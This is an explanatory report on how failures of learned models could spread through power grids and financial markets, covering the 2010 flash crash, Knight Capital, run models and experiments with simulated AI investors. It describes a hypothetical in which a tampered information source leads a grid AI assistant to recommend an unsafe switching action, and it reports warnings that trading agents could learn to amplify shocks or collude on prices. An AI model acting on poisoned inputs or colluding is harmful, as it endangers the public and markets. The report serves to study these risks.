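# How AI failures could spread through critical infrastructure, and how to decide on safeguards after one

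## What learned models do in critical systems, and the decision a failure forces

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm public safety or the economy, such as power, payments, financial markets, air traffic control and water. Automation has run large parts of these systems for decades, and most of it follows fixed rules. A relay opens a circuit when the current passes a set value, and a trading program sells when a price drops below a set level. An engineer chose each value, and anyone who reads the rule can predict what the machine will do.

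A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build one that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, engineers collect years of weather readings and the demand that followed, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its forecasts fit the record. The line between learned models and ordinary statistics is blurry. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, treats simple regressions and decision trees as traditional methods and notes that people disagree about whether some machine learning counts as AI.

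The way training works also explains how a model can fail without warning. Given $n$ past examples, each pairing conditions $x_i$ with an outcome $y_i$, the procedure looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's forecast under conditions $x$, and $L$ measures how far off it was. Each term in the sum comes from a past day, so if the coldest day on record was −8°C, no term tests the forecast for −20°C. Two models that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts for a day that cold, and both will still return an ordinary-looking number of megawatts. Engineers call this kind of departure from past conditions "distribution shift".

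Fixed-rule programs also break in unforeseen conditions, but an engineer can look up what the rule does at −20°C. With a large learned model, the main way to find out is to run it. Engineers can add a monitor that flags unusual inputs, though it may miss a new combination of individually normal readings. The problem is worse in markets, because the days when a model matters most are often the ones it was least prepared for. The Dutch markets regulator AFM points out in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that periods of stress depart from the historical patterns on which firms train and validate their models.

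### Four levels of use

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what stands between it and the physical or financial world.

In forecasting, the model produces a number, and a person or other software decides what to do with it. FMSB gives the example of a program that spreads a large order over the day so that it trades near the average price. In that program, learned models predict prices and volumes, while conventional code splits the order, schedules the pieces and sends them.

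When a model advises, it recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. One example is a control-room assistant that reads manuals and incident tickets, then proposes a switching step.

A model acts under supervision when its output takes effect directly, within limits that people have set and with people able to step in. A smart order router, which picks the exchange for each order, can work this way. Each choice is easy, but the router makes too many, too quickly, for people to check each one. Firms therefore put separate controls, such as caps on order size, between the model and the market.

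A model acts alone when it starts and completes actions with little or no human involvement in real time.

An AI agent is a learned model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It may act under supervision or alone, but a system that only makes recommendations is not an agent in this sense. Surveys use the word more loosely, so their headline numbers need careful interpretation. In practice, a model meant only to advise is in effect acting if a tired operator accepts every recommendation.

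### How far each level has spread

The most useful count for finance comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the 105 firms that completed the full survey. About 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, or expected to in the coming year.

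These are shares of firms, which are a poor guide to shares of activity. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material. The 2% of firms with autonomous agents could be two small firms or two large banks, and the large banks would matter more. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the firms that took part.

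A much higher figure of 52% is also quoted for the share of financial firms running agentic AI, but it includes firms that are only piloting it. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a survey of 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The report puts 52% of them in "active adoption", made up of 29% running pilots and 23% that have moved past trials, so 23% is the better figure for actual use. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52% as experimenting. Participation was voluntary, and the sample leans towards small firms, with more than a third having about 50 employees or fewer. Even the 23% figure does not show how much the systems may do on their own.

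Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed larger institutions in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of the firms used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, mostly for retrieving information, drafting, software development and operational workflows. Some uses were related to trading.

The sources agree that fully autonomous AI trading is not widespread, but fewer of them are independent than the number of citations suggests. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. The speech cites the FMSB review for this claim, so the two count as one piece of evidence. FMSB relied on conversations with its own members, who have some interest in their controls looking adequate. They described learned models mainly as components of larger trading systems,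 with none fully autonomous. The AFM, a regulator, reached a similar view: machine learning is widespread in algorithmic trading, but fully autonomous trading by agents is not. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Financial Times*, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. All of this describes 2026, and Breeden warned that it could change quickly.

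Grid operators use learned models mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and to speed up planning studies. Models that advise control-room staff or control the grid automatically are mostly at the pilot stage. There seems to be no grid equivalent of the UK finance survey, so nobody can put a reliable percentage on each level. A model that only forecasts can still do damage if a bad forecast leads operators to schedule too little generation, but people and conventional software have a chance to catch the error first.

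### How a local failure becomes a large one

In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the next to fail. Suppose two parallel power lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60. If one trips, the other has to carry all 120, so its protective relay disconnects it too. The town at the far end loses power even though both relays worked as designed.

In a common-mode failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness, without one bringing down another. If two banks buy the same fraud-screening model and the supplier sends out a faulty update, for example, both could start rejecting valid card payments. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 caused this kind of failure on a far larger scale, though the fault was in conventional security software, not a learned model.

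Cascades and common-mode failures need different remedies. Operators can stop a cascade by cutting the connection it travels along. Cutting the connection between the two banks would not help because the fault is already inside both, so the supplier has to withdraw the update. A common-mode failure can also start a cascade, for example if customers of both banks switch to a third and overload it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warn that shared models, shared data and synchronised automation can create routes for failure that do not appear on a map of physical links. An operator with a complete map of those links may still not know that a neighbouring utility depends on the same model.

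A system is tightly coupled when its parts affect each other faster than people can step in. A warehouse with a week's stock is loosely coupled to its suppliers, because a missed delivery leaves days to find another. Electricity systems and electronic markets leave far less time to respond. In April 2025, according to the AFM, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of US shares swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, adding trillions of dollars in market value and then losing them again before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes the speed partly to trading models that take in news and social media, but it does not separate trades by learned models from trades by fixed-rule algorithms or by people. The episode is therefore good evidence of tight coupling,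 but it is hard to tell from it how much learned models contributed.

As of early December 2026, no public investigation has traced a large infrastructure cascade to a learned model, and the run of technology outages in November 2026 has not changed that. But few firms let these models act alone, so there have been few opportunities for such a cascade, and we can infer little from this record about what would happen if many more firms did.

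### The order of decisions

A hypothetical case from Thapa and colleagues shows what a failure would require of the people in charge. A company that runs a high-voltage grid uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support operators' decisions. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's information sources. While the grid is under strain, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that appears to follow procedure. An operator, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it. The action stresses neighbouring systems, and other tools keep reusing the wrong information.

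Operators must first halt the failure, and they may have only minutes. They need a kill switch, which immediately stops an automated system whatever it is doing, and a fallback, the simpler system or manual procedure that takes over. Markets also have circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit, and Breeden has raised the question of a market-wide equivalent for faulty AI models. In the grid case, besides stopping the assistant, operators must reverse the switching that has already happened and remove the wrong information from other tools.

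Investigators next look for the root cause, the fault without which the failure would not have happened. The grid case has several candidates: the tampered source, an assistant that had no means of checking it, a procedure that let one tired person approve a switching step, and perhaps a grid running with too little margin. Removing any one of them might have prevented the damage. The cause that investigators emphasise will influence whether the remedy focuses on the vendor, the operator or the grid's planners. They can weigh the candidates only if somebody saved the assistant's logs, its inputs and the exact version of the model before engineers restarted everything.

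An investigation can take months, so officials must decide whether to act before they know the cause. Other grid companies may be using the same assistant. If the fault lies in something they share, they remain exposed while officials wait. If the fault was local, ordering every company to switch the assistant off removes a useful tool from unaffected control rooms and leaves the real weakness in place. There is also political pressure to act early, because a shocking event opens a policy window, a short period in which measures that were politically impossible can pass, and the window may close before the investigators report.

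If the authorities do act, the wording of the measure determines what it covers. A ban on AI in control rooms would cover the demand forecasts, which played no part in the accident, but not a conventional program that reads the same tampered source. A rule that a second person must confirm any switching step proposed by software fits the known facts better, though it would slow switching somewhat. The sensible first measure is usually a temporary safeguard, which is a restriction imposed soon after a failure with a stated end date or a condition for lifting it.

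The last step is to revise the temporary safeguard once the investigation is finished. If the root cause was the vendor's handling of its sources, the second signature may be unnecessary and a duty on vendors may be overdue. By then public attention will probably have moved on, and officials will have little to gain from reopening a rule that appears to be working. Whoever writes the temporary safeguard therefore has to decide at the start who will review it, on what date, and what happens if nobody does.

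## Tracing how a failure spreads in financial markets

A market can fall a long way without any computer fault, because some investors have to sell when prices drop. For example, a fund might hold £100 million of shares, bought with £20 million of its investors' money and £80 million of borrowing. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20% of the portfolio. If share prices fall by 1%, the portfolio is worth £99 million but the debt is still £80 million, so the fund's own £19 million is only 19.2% of the total. To get back to 20%, the fund has to sell £4 million of shares, about 4% of its holdings, and use the money to repay debt, which leaves a portfolio of £95 million.

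One fund's £4 million hardly matters, but if many funds borrow on similar terms, they all sell at once. Buyers demand a lower price for taking so much stock, so the price drops again. The second drop puts the funds back in breach and forces them to sell more, which creates a selling loop.

Let $g$ be the further fall, in per cent, that each 1% fall causes. A shock of 1% leads to a second fall of $g$%, which leads to a third of $g^2$%, and so on. As long as $g$ is below 1, the falls add up to

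$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

With $g = 0.5$, the falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the price ends 2% down. With $g = 0.9$, it ends 10% down, so the final fall is five times as large even though $g$ has less than doubled. If $g$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out of shares, new buyers arrive, or a circuit breaker pauses trading.

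We can write $g$ as $s \times k$, where $s$ is the percentage of their holdings that funds must sell after a 1% fall, and $k$ is the percentage by which the price drops for each 1% of holdings sold. The fund above has $s = 4$, so a $k$ of 0.125 gives $g = 0.5$. If some of the usual buyers withdraw and $k$ doubles to 0.25, $g$ rises to 1 and the loop no longer dies out, even though $s$ is still 4.

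In real markets, $g$ changes during a fall. It rises when buyers withdraw and drops when bargain hunters come in, and nobody can observe its value beforehand. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what would make a fall worse than for forecasting one.

The loop does not require AI. In its July 2026 stability report, the Bank of England warned that investors might reassess the prospects of AI companies and set off a fall in share prices. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) lists what could amplify the fall: high concentration, more borrowing, and "momentum" positions, which are bets that recent price moves will continue. This warning is about people who own shares in AI companies, whether humans or software do their trading. Headlines about AI and financial stability often confuse it with the separate worry that learned models will do the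 selling.

### How learned models could strengthen the loop

Suppose ten firms hold similar positions, and each would respond to a 1% fall in price by selling enough to push the price down another 0.09%. If only one firm reacts, $g$ is 0.09 and the price falls by about 1.1% in total. If all ten react, because they run the same model or models trained in the same way, $g$ is 0.9 and the price falls by 10% in total. This is herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time. A supervisor who tested each firm's model separately would miss this effect, because each model does little harm on its own.

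Different models can fail together if they use the same data. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined in November 2026 what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. The false tariff rumour of April 2025 suggests that one piece of false information can be enough to move a market, regardless of how much of that day's trading came from machine-learning models.

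Faster selling can make the total fall larger because some buyers need time to act. A pension fund willing to buy shares at a 5% discount may need an afternoon to decide, so if the loop ends in four minutes, the fund can't buy in time to limit the fall. The formula for the loop has no term for time, so speed affects the total fall only through $k$, which is higher when selling is faster.

Neural networks may also learn to worsen a market fall, a risk that fixed-rule programs do not pose in the same way. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, said that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" (quoted in Reuters, 2024). A trading model that has bet on a fall in prices earns more the further they fall. If its training rewards only profit, it may learn that selling into a weak market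 is profitable, even if no programmer thought of that strategy. Hall was describing a possibility, not an observed case.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented fast cascade in a modern market happened before learned models were used much in trading. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. It closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

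Investors were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. The regulators' staff paid particular attention to the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. By 2:30 pm the value of waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. Traders call this a loss of liquidity, and it means that a smaller sale can move the price.

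At 2:32 pm a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used a program that placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished within about 20 minutes. Once in the 12 months before the crash, the same firm had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, partly because people handled some of it and took the price into account.

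High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use computers to trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions, so they soon wanted to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3%. The firms then traded largely with one another, which the staffs compared to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

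This passing back and forth raised trading volume, the only thing the selling program measured. For example, if 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a 9% rule sells 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around twice as often, the rule sells 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Despite the heavy trading that afternoon, waiting buy orders had shrunk by 2:45 to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The program's designers had presumably taken heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales.

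The fall spread to ordinary shares through traders who profit from price differences between the two markets. When the E-Mini became cheap relative to the shares in the index, they bought the futures and sold the shares. Many firms that normally quote prices for individual shares had software that paused trading after an unusually large move so that staff could check the data. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers had posted to satisfy a formal duty and never expected anyone to use. Shares in some well-known companies traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* summarises the official report's separate section on these cases, saying that the loss of liquidity led some securities to trade at absurd prices.

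At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

### The dispute over its cause

The two commissions' staffs concluded that the chain began with the 75,000-contract sale. Their report carried a notice that the commissions had expressed no view on its conclusions, and people criticized the report within a day.

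CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the firm had sold more than half of its contracts after the market turned. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low point, which leaves about 40,000, or more than half, for afterwards. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the regulators' preliminary report described one firm that sold without buying from 2:32 to 2:51. So the program was selling faster during the recovery than during the fall. Sales on that scale pushed the market down at 2:44 but did not stop it from recovering at 2:48, and the obvious difference is the number of buyers. The program's earlier sales may well have driven the buyers away, so this does not rule it out as a cause. It does suggest that $k$ mattered at least as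 much as the size of the sale.

Public suspicion fell on high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this suspicion in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using exchange records that show who was on each side of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They identified the most active short-term traders and compared how they behaved on ordinary days and during the fall. The high-frequency traders kept to the same pattern of buying a little, holding briefly and selling again. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their response had made it worse. Software that behaves normally can therefore still contribute to a cascade if its normal behaviour includes closing positions quickly.

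Another possible cause emerged in April 2015, five years after the crash, when US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply and demand. The CFTC said that on 6 May his orders had made up between 20% and 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-Mini market. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But the program that placed the orders had stopped running at about 2:40 pm, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) reexamined the data and judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the staffs' original explanation, a badly executed large sale in an already fragile market.

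That remains the most plausible account, though people had hoped to find a single culprit. Both the sale and the shortage of buyers may be root causes. A regulator who could remove only one would have had a more lasting effect by addressing the shortage of buyers, since somebody will always have a large position to sell.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a fault inside Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, did great damage with almost no cascade. On 1 August 2012, the firm switched on new software for handling small investors' orders. The following account comes from the SEC's October 2013 order fining the firm.

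The new code was meant to run on eight servers, but a technician had copied it to only seven. The eighth still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Programmers had reused Power Peg's old software flag to turn on the new feature. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which broke each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. Engineers had broken the check that should have stopped it when they moved that part of the code in 2005, so the server kept sending orders.

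Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flagged orders then started the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days.

The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. The market as a whole did not follow, partly because the selling loop never started. Knight's program was buying some stocks and selling others, so it did not push the whole market one way and force leveraged funds to sell. Also, no other firm had the same fault. The outcome would have been very different if the faulty function had come from a supplier that served twenty brokers.

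Both events involved fixed-rule algorithms. The 9% rule ran as written, and so did Power Peg, on a server from which it should have been removed. Neither event is evidence about how learned models behave, but together they show how quickly buyers disappear, how a fall in futures reaches shares, and how much a firm can lose before its staff work out what is going on. These findings would still apply to a learned model, because it would trade in the same market. Its failure would also be harder to diagnose, because nobody could read its code afterwards and find the rule responsible.

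### A model of who runs first

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) tries to work out in general terms what changes when AI joins a market. It models a crisis as the result of one choice by each investor, who either runs, by selling or withdrawing funding, or stays. The financial system's resilience, $\theta$, is the share of investors whose running it can survive. If $\theta$ is 0.3, a crisis occurs once more than 30% run. Running pays nothing. Staying costs $c$, for example in interest on a loan, and brings in $b$ if there is no crisis. An investor who stays therefore gains $b - c$ if there is no crisis and loses $c$ if there is one.

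Nobody knows $\theta$ exactly, and nobody knows what the others will do. Each investor gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of $\theta$ and runs if the signal is too low. The outcome hangs on the investor who is exactly undecided. That person has no idea how many others will run and treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the chance that the system survives is simply $\theta$. Staying is then worth $b\theta - c$ on average, which is zero when

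$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}$$

Investors run below this threshold and stay above it. If staying costs 4 and brings in 10, the threshold is 0.4, so the system collapses whenever it could not survive a run by 40% of investors, even if nothing else is wrong with it.

AI enters the model in three places. First, it may give investors a more precise estimate of the state of the market. The threshold stays at 0.4, but behaviour changes more sharply around it. Investors with poor information sometimes run needlessly when the market is just above the threshold, or stay by mistake when it is just below. With better information, they stay in the first case and everybody runs in the second. Small scares therefore become rarer, and the runs that do happen involve more of the investors.

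Second, AI systems tend to use the same data and share designs. When public information is precise compared with what each investor knows privately, the economic model can have more than one equilibrium. Everyone staying and everyone running are then both self-fulfilling, and public news can tip the market from one to the other. Danielsson and Uthemann add that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could tip it.

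The third change is speed, and it does move the threshold. Suppose that a fraction $\mu$ of investors use AI and always get out when they try to, while human investors succeed only with probability $p$. The threshold becomes

$$\theta^* = \frac{c}{b}\,\big[(1-\mu)\,p + \mu\big]$$

With $c/b = 0.4$ and humans who get out half the time, the threshold is 0.2 in a market of humans, 0.3 if half the investors use AI, and 0.4 if all do. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 is equally likely, moving from no investors using AI to all of them using it doubles the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%. The chance rises because each investor who gets out makes staying more dangerous for the rest, while a slow investor who fails to get out does them no harm.

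Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe, so that what once took days or weeks could happen in minutes or hours. The mathematics supports part of this, since runs in the model are more complete and occur under a wider range of conditions. It does not show how long a crisis lasts, because all the investors in the model decide once and no time passes. The claim about minutes and hours rests on a separate, reasonable argument that computers trade quickly. The speed formula also does not depend on learning. A fast fixed-rule program would raise the threshold just as much, so a good deal of this effect may have arrived with electronic trading decades ago.

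Danielsson and Uthemann also assume in their model that AI interprets the market better than people do, but they concede that this advantage may not extend to unprecedented crises, which matter most here. In their account, AI can stabilize or destabilize the financial system, depending on the size of the shock and how well the authorities have prepared.

### Experiments with simulated investors

A model of this kind assumes that investors reason well. Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti put AI investors in a similar situation to see how they would behave. The four economists give the full account in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, and a summary in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, from May 2026. Both papers express their own views, not the bank's.

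The experiment is a game in which investors in a mutual fund choose whether to redeem, which means taking their money out early, or stay until the fund's investment matures. Redemptions hurt those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay those who leave. Suppose 100 investors have £1 each in a fund that can raise only 80p per pound of assets in a hurry. If 50 of them take out £1 each, the fund must sell assets worth £62.50, leaving £37.50 for the other 50, or 75p each. An investor who expects more people to leave therefore has more reason to leave too.

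In economic theory, sensible investors should all redeem when the fundamentals are weak, meaning the fund's investment has poor prospects, and all stay when they are strong. In between, either result is consistent with the theory, because each investor should do what the others do.

Anand and colleagues tried two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The other was a large language model, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it before deciding. Several copies played at once, each making its own decisions. The researchers then varied the conditions.

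| Conditions | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| All see the fundamentals, no risk of default | All switch together at one sharp threshold | Follow theory when fundamentals are weak or strong, split in between |
| The fund's investment may default | All redeem, even when fundamentals are strong | Much as before, with no redemptions when fundamentals are strong |
| Each sees only a noisy private signal | Some keep redeeming, more than would be best for the group | Agree closely on the threshold that theory predicts |

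In the second row, adding a risk of default should have changed nothing, because the game was built so that only average returns matter to the investors. The language models treated the risk as irrelevant, but the Q-learning investors all withdrew from a healthy fund.

The explanation is the "hot stove effect", a term that Denrell and March introduced in 2001. It goes back to Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Some made-up payoffs show how it works. Redeeming always pays 1. Staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, so it pays 1.8 on average and is clearly better. After each result $r$, the program adjusts its estimate $Q$ of what the chosen action is worth:

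$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the program gives to recent results. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the program has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.8. One default lowers that estimate to 0.9. This is less than the 1 it gets from redeeming, so it redeems from then on and never gets the good results from staying that would correct the estimate. If a run of luck made it overestimate redeeming instead, the error would correct itself, because the program would keep redeeming and the results would bring the estimate back down.

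A lower learning rate makes the trap harder to fall into, because several defaults would then have to occur close together. Exploration, in which the program occasionally tries the action that appears worse, has the same effect, and Anand and colleagues attribute their result partly to limited exploration. But exploration can backfire when many programs learn together, because by the time one of them tries staying again, the others may be redeeming, and the resulting loss reinforces its mistaken estimate that staying is worse.

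The language models failed quite differently. In the middle range, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed. The researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that these differing predictions were behind the split. Each line of reasoning was sound, but the instructions gave no reason to favour one prediction over another. This counts against the simplest version of the fear about shared models, that firms with the same model will always make the same trade. Their trades may differ when the right action depends on guessing what others will do.

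Giving each language model its own slightly inaccurate signal removed most of the disagreement, which fits what Danielsson and Uthemann found. Investors who all see the same public figure can only guess what the others will do, while private information that differs between them gives each a reason to act on what they know. Both results suggest that a market is harder to predict when every model reads the same data feed than when sources vary.

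Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve discussion series, number 2025-090). In these studies, each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and then decides whether to buy or sell. Traders herd when they ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The language models relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than the human subjects had. On this evidence, AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

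However, models explicitly told to maximise profit could be led to herd in cases where herding is profitable. Following others is often profitable because ten earlier purchases reflect ten hints, while a trader has only one. Hansen and Lee note that this kind of herding can make prices more accurate but still carry risks for stability. Trading firms would presumably tell their models to maximise profit, so this version of the experiment is probably closer to how firms would use them.

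In Project Logos, the Bank of England is working on simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden as saying in June 2026 that the aim is to understand "which aspects of agent design could drive herding behaviour". She described the project as an experiment still under way. If it works, it could be more useful in practice than another demonstration that herding is possible, because a regulator can ask firms to change a learning rate or an instruction but can do little with a general warning.

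Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech, *Principals and Agents*, at a quantitative finance workshop. He said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Collusion could also affect the selling loop. Earlier experiments reviewed by Anand and colleagues found that Q-learning programs setting prices learned to keep them high without communicating. If programs that quote share prices learned to do the same, buying and selling would cost more on ordinary days, and there might already be few orders when a shock came.

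A year earlier, in October 2025, Hall had told a committee of MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. This is compatible with the later statement, which was about what agents could do.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning on 16 November 2026. He said that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading, and that agents acting for ordinary bank customers could speed up bank runs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing earnings at AI companies rather than herd-like trading.

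### How far the simulations carry over

The mutual fund game leaves out second-to-second price changes and bargain hunters waiting to buy. Its investors have only two choices, so they can't sell a tenth of a holding and wait. The result is about runs on funds, and Anand and colleagues extend it to bank runs and currency attacks, which have a similar structure. Nobody has yet tested well whether it also applies to a falling share market.

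The AI investors also differed from most of those in use because they were fully autonomous. Agents in UK finance mostly support human decisions, according to Legal 500. If a Q-learning program inside a trading firm began selling heavily, it would hit the firm's limits on order size, or its owners would notice the losses and replace it. But firms' limits might also force them to sell at the same moment, much as the lender's 20% rule forced the fund to sell at the start.

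Some figures make the match look closer than it is. Anand and colleagues' summary cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Similar figures have circulated for years as estimates of all algorithmic trading, including trading that follows fixed rules. Even if most of this trading uses learned models in some way, a model that forecasts the next minute's trading volume is very different from an agent that decides whether to run.

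The hot stove effect is a more reliable finding than the language-model results because it follows from the way trial-and-error learning works. Researchers had described it in people and organisations long before anyone tested for it in simulated investors. It should appear wherever a program learns from its own results and stops trying an option that has given bad ones, though its strength will depend on settings such as the learning rate. Hansen and Lee found that changing a language model's instructions altered its behaviour, and developers replace their models every few months. A finding from 2025 models may not hold for those on sale at the end of 2026, so anyone who relies on one should have it repeated on current models with the instructions that trading firms use.

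A harder test would be to make a simulated market reproduce a real event. Regulators have records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May 2010, including each trader's identity. If a simulation using the fixed-rule programs of 2010 produced something like that day's fall, researchers could replace some of the programs with learned models and see whether the fall became deeper or shallower. The evidence would still be limited to one event in one market.

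### The case that AI could steady markets

Much of the same evidence also supports a more hopeful view. People panic, and in the Federal Reserve experiment they followed the crowd more than language models did. In the fund game, language models stayed invested when that made sense. Danielsson and Uthemann's first mechanism, better information, means fewer investors run from a sound institution by mistake. The Bank of England warned of herding in a policy paper but said that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce it, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

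A model that buys an asset when its price drops below what it is worth lowers the loop's $g$. Suppose forced sales alone would give a $g$ of 0.9, and such buyers push the price back up by 0.3% for each 1% it falls. Then $g$ is 0.6, and a 1% shock ends as a fall of 2.5% instead of 10%. A well-designed model can also buy fast enough to help in a four-minute crash, when a pension fund that takes an afternoon to decide would be too late.

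AI models that buy when prices fall can steady a market only if they keep buying on the worst day. On 6 May 2010, many of the firms that normally supplied liquidity stopped because their software paused when prices moved too far. A cautious firm would surely fit the same kind of pause to a learned model, and might have more reason to, because the model would be operating outside its training conditions. So AI could plausibly make markets calmer on most days, and that apparent calm could lead investors to borrow more, while AI did little to help on the rare day when buyers are scarce. Months of smooth trading would not show whether the models would keep buying on such a day. Supervisors would learn more by asking each large firm at what price move its buying models switch off, and counting how many switch off at the same point.

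## Tracing how a failure spreads in a power grid

Operators can't pause a power grid while they work out what went wrong, as an exchange can pause trading, because the grid's wires store almost no energy. When someone switches on a kettle, a power station or battery has to supply the extra power at that moment.

A mismatch between supply and demand first changes the speed of heavy machines. Most large power stations contain a turbine and generator that weigh hundreds of tonnes and spin in step with every other such machine on the grid. These machines speed up when customers use less power than the stations produce and slow down when customers use more. Their speed determines the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. Operators try to hold it close to 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.

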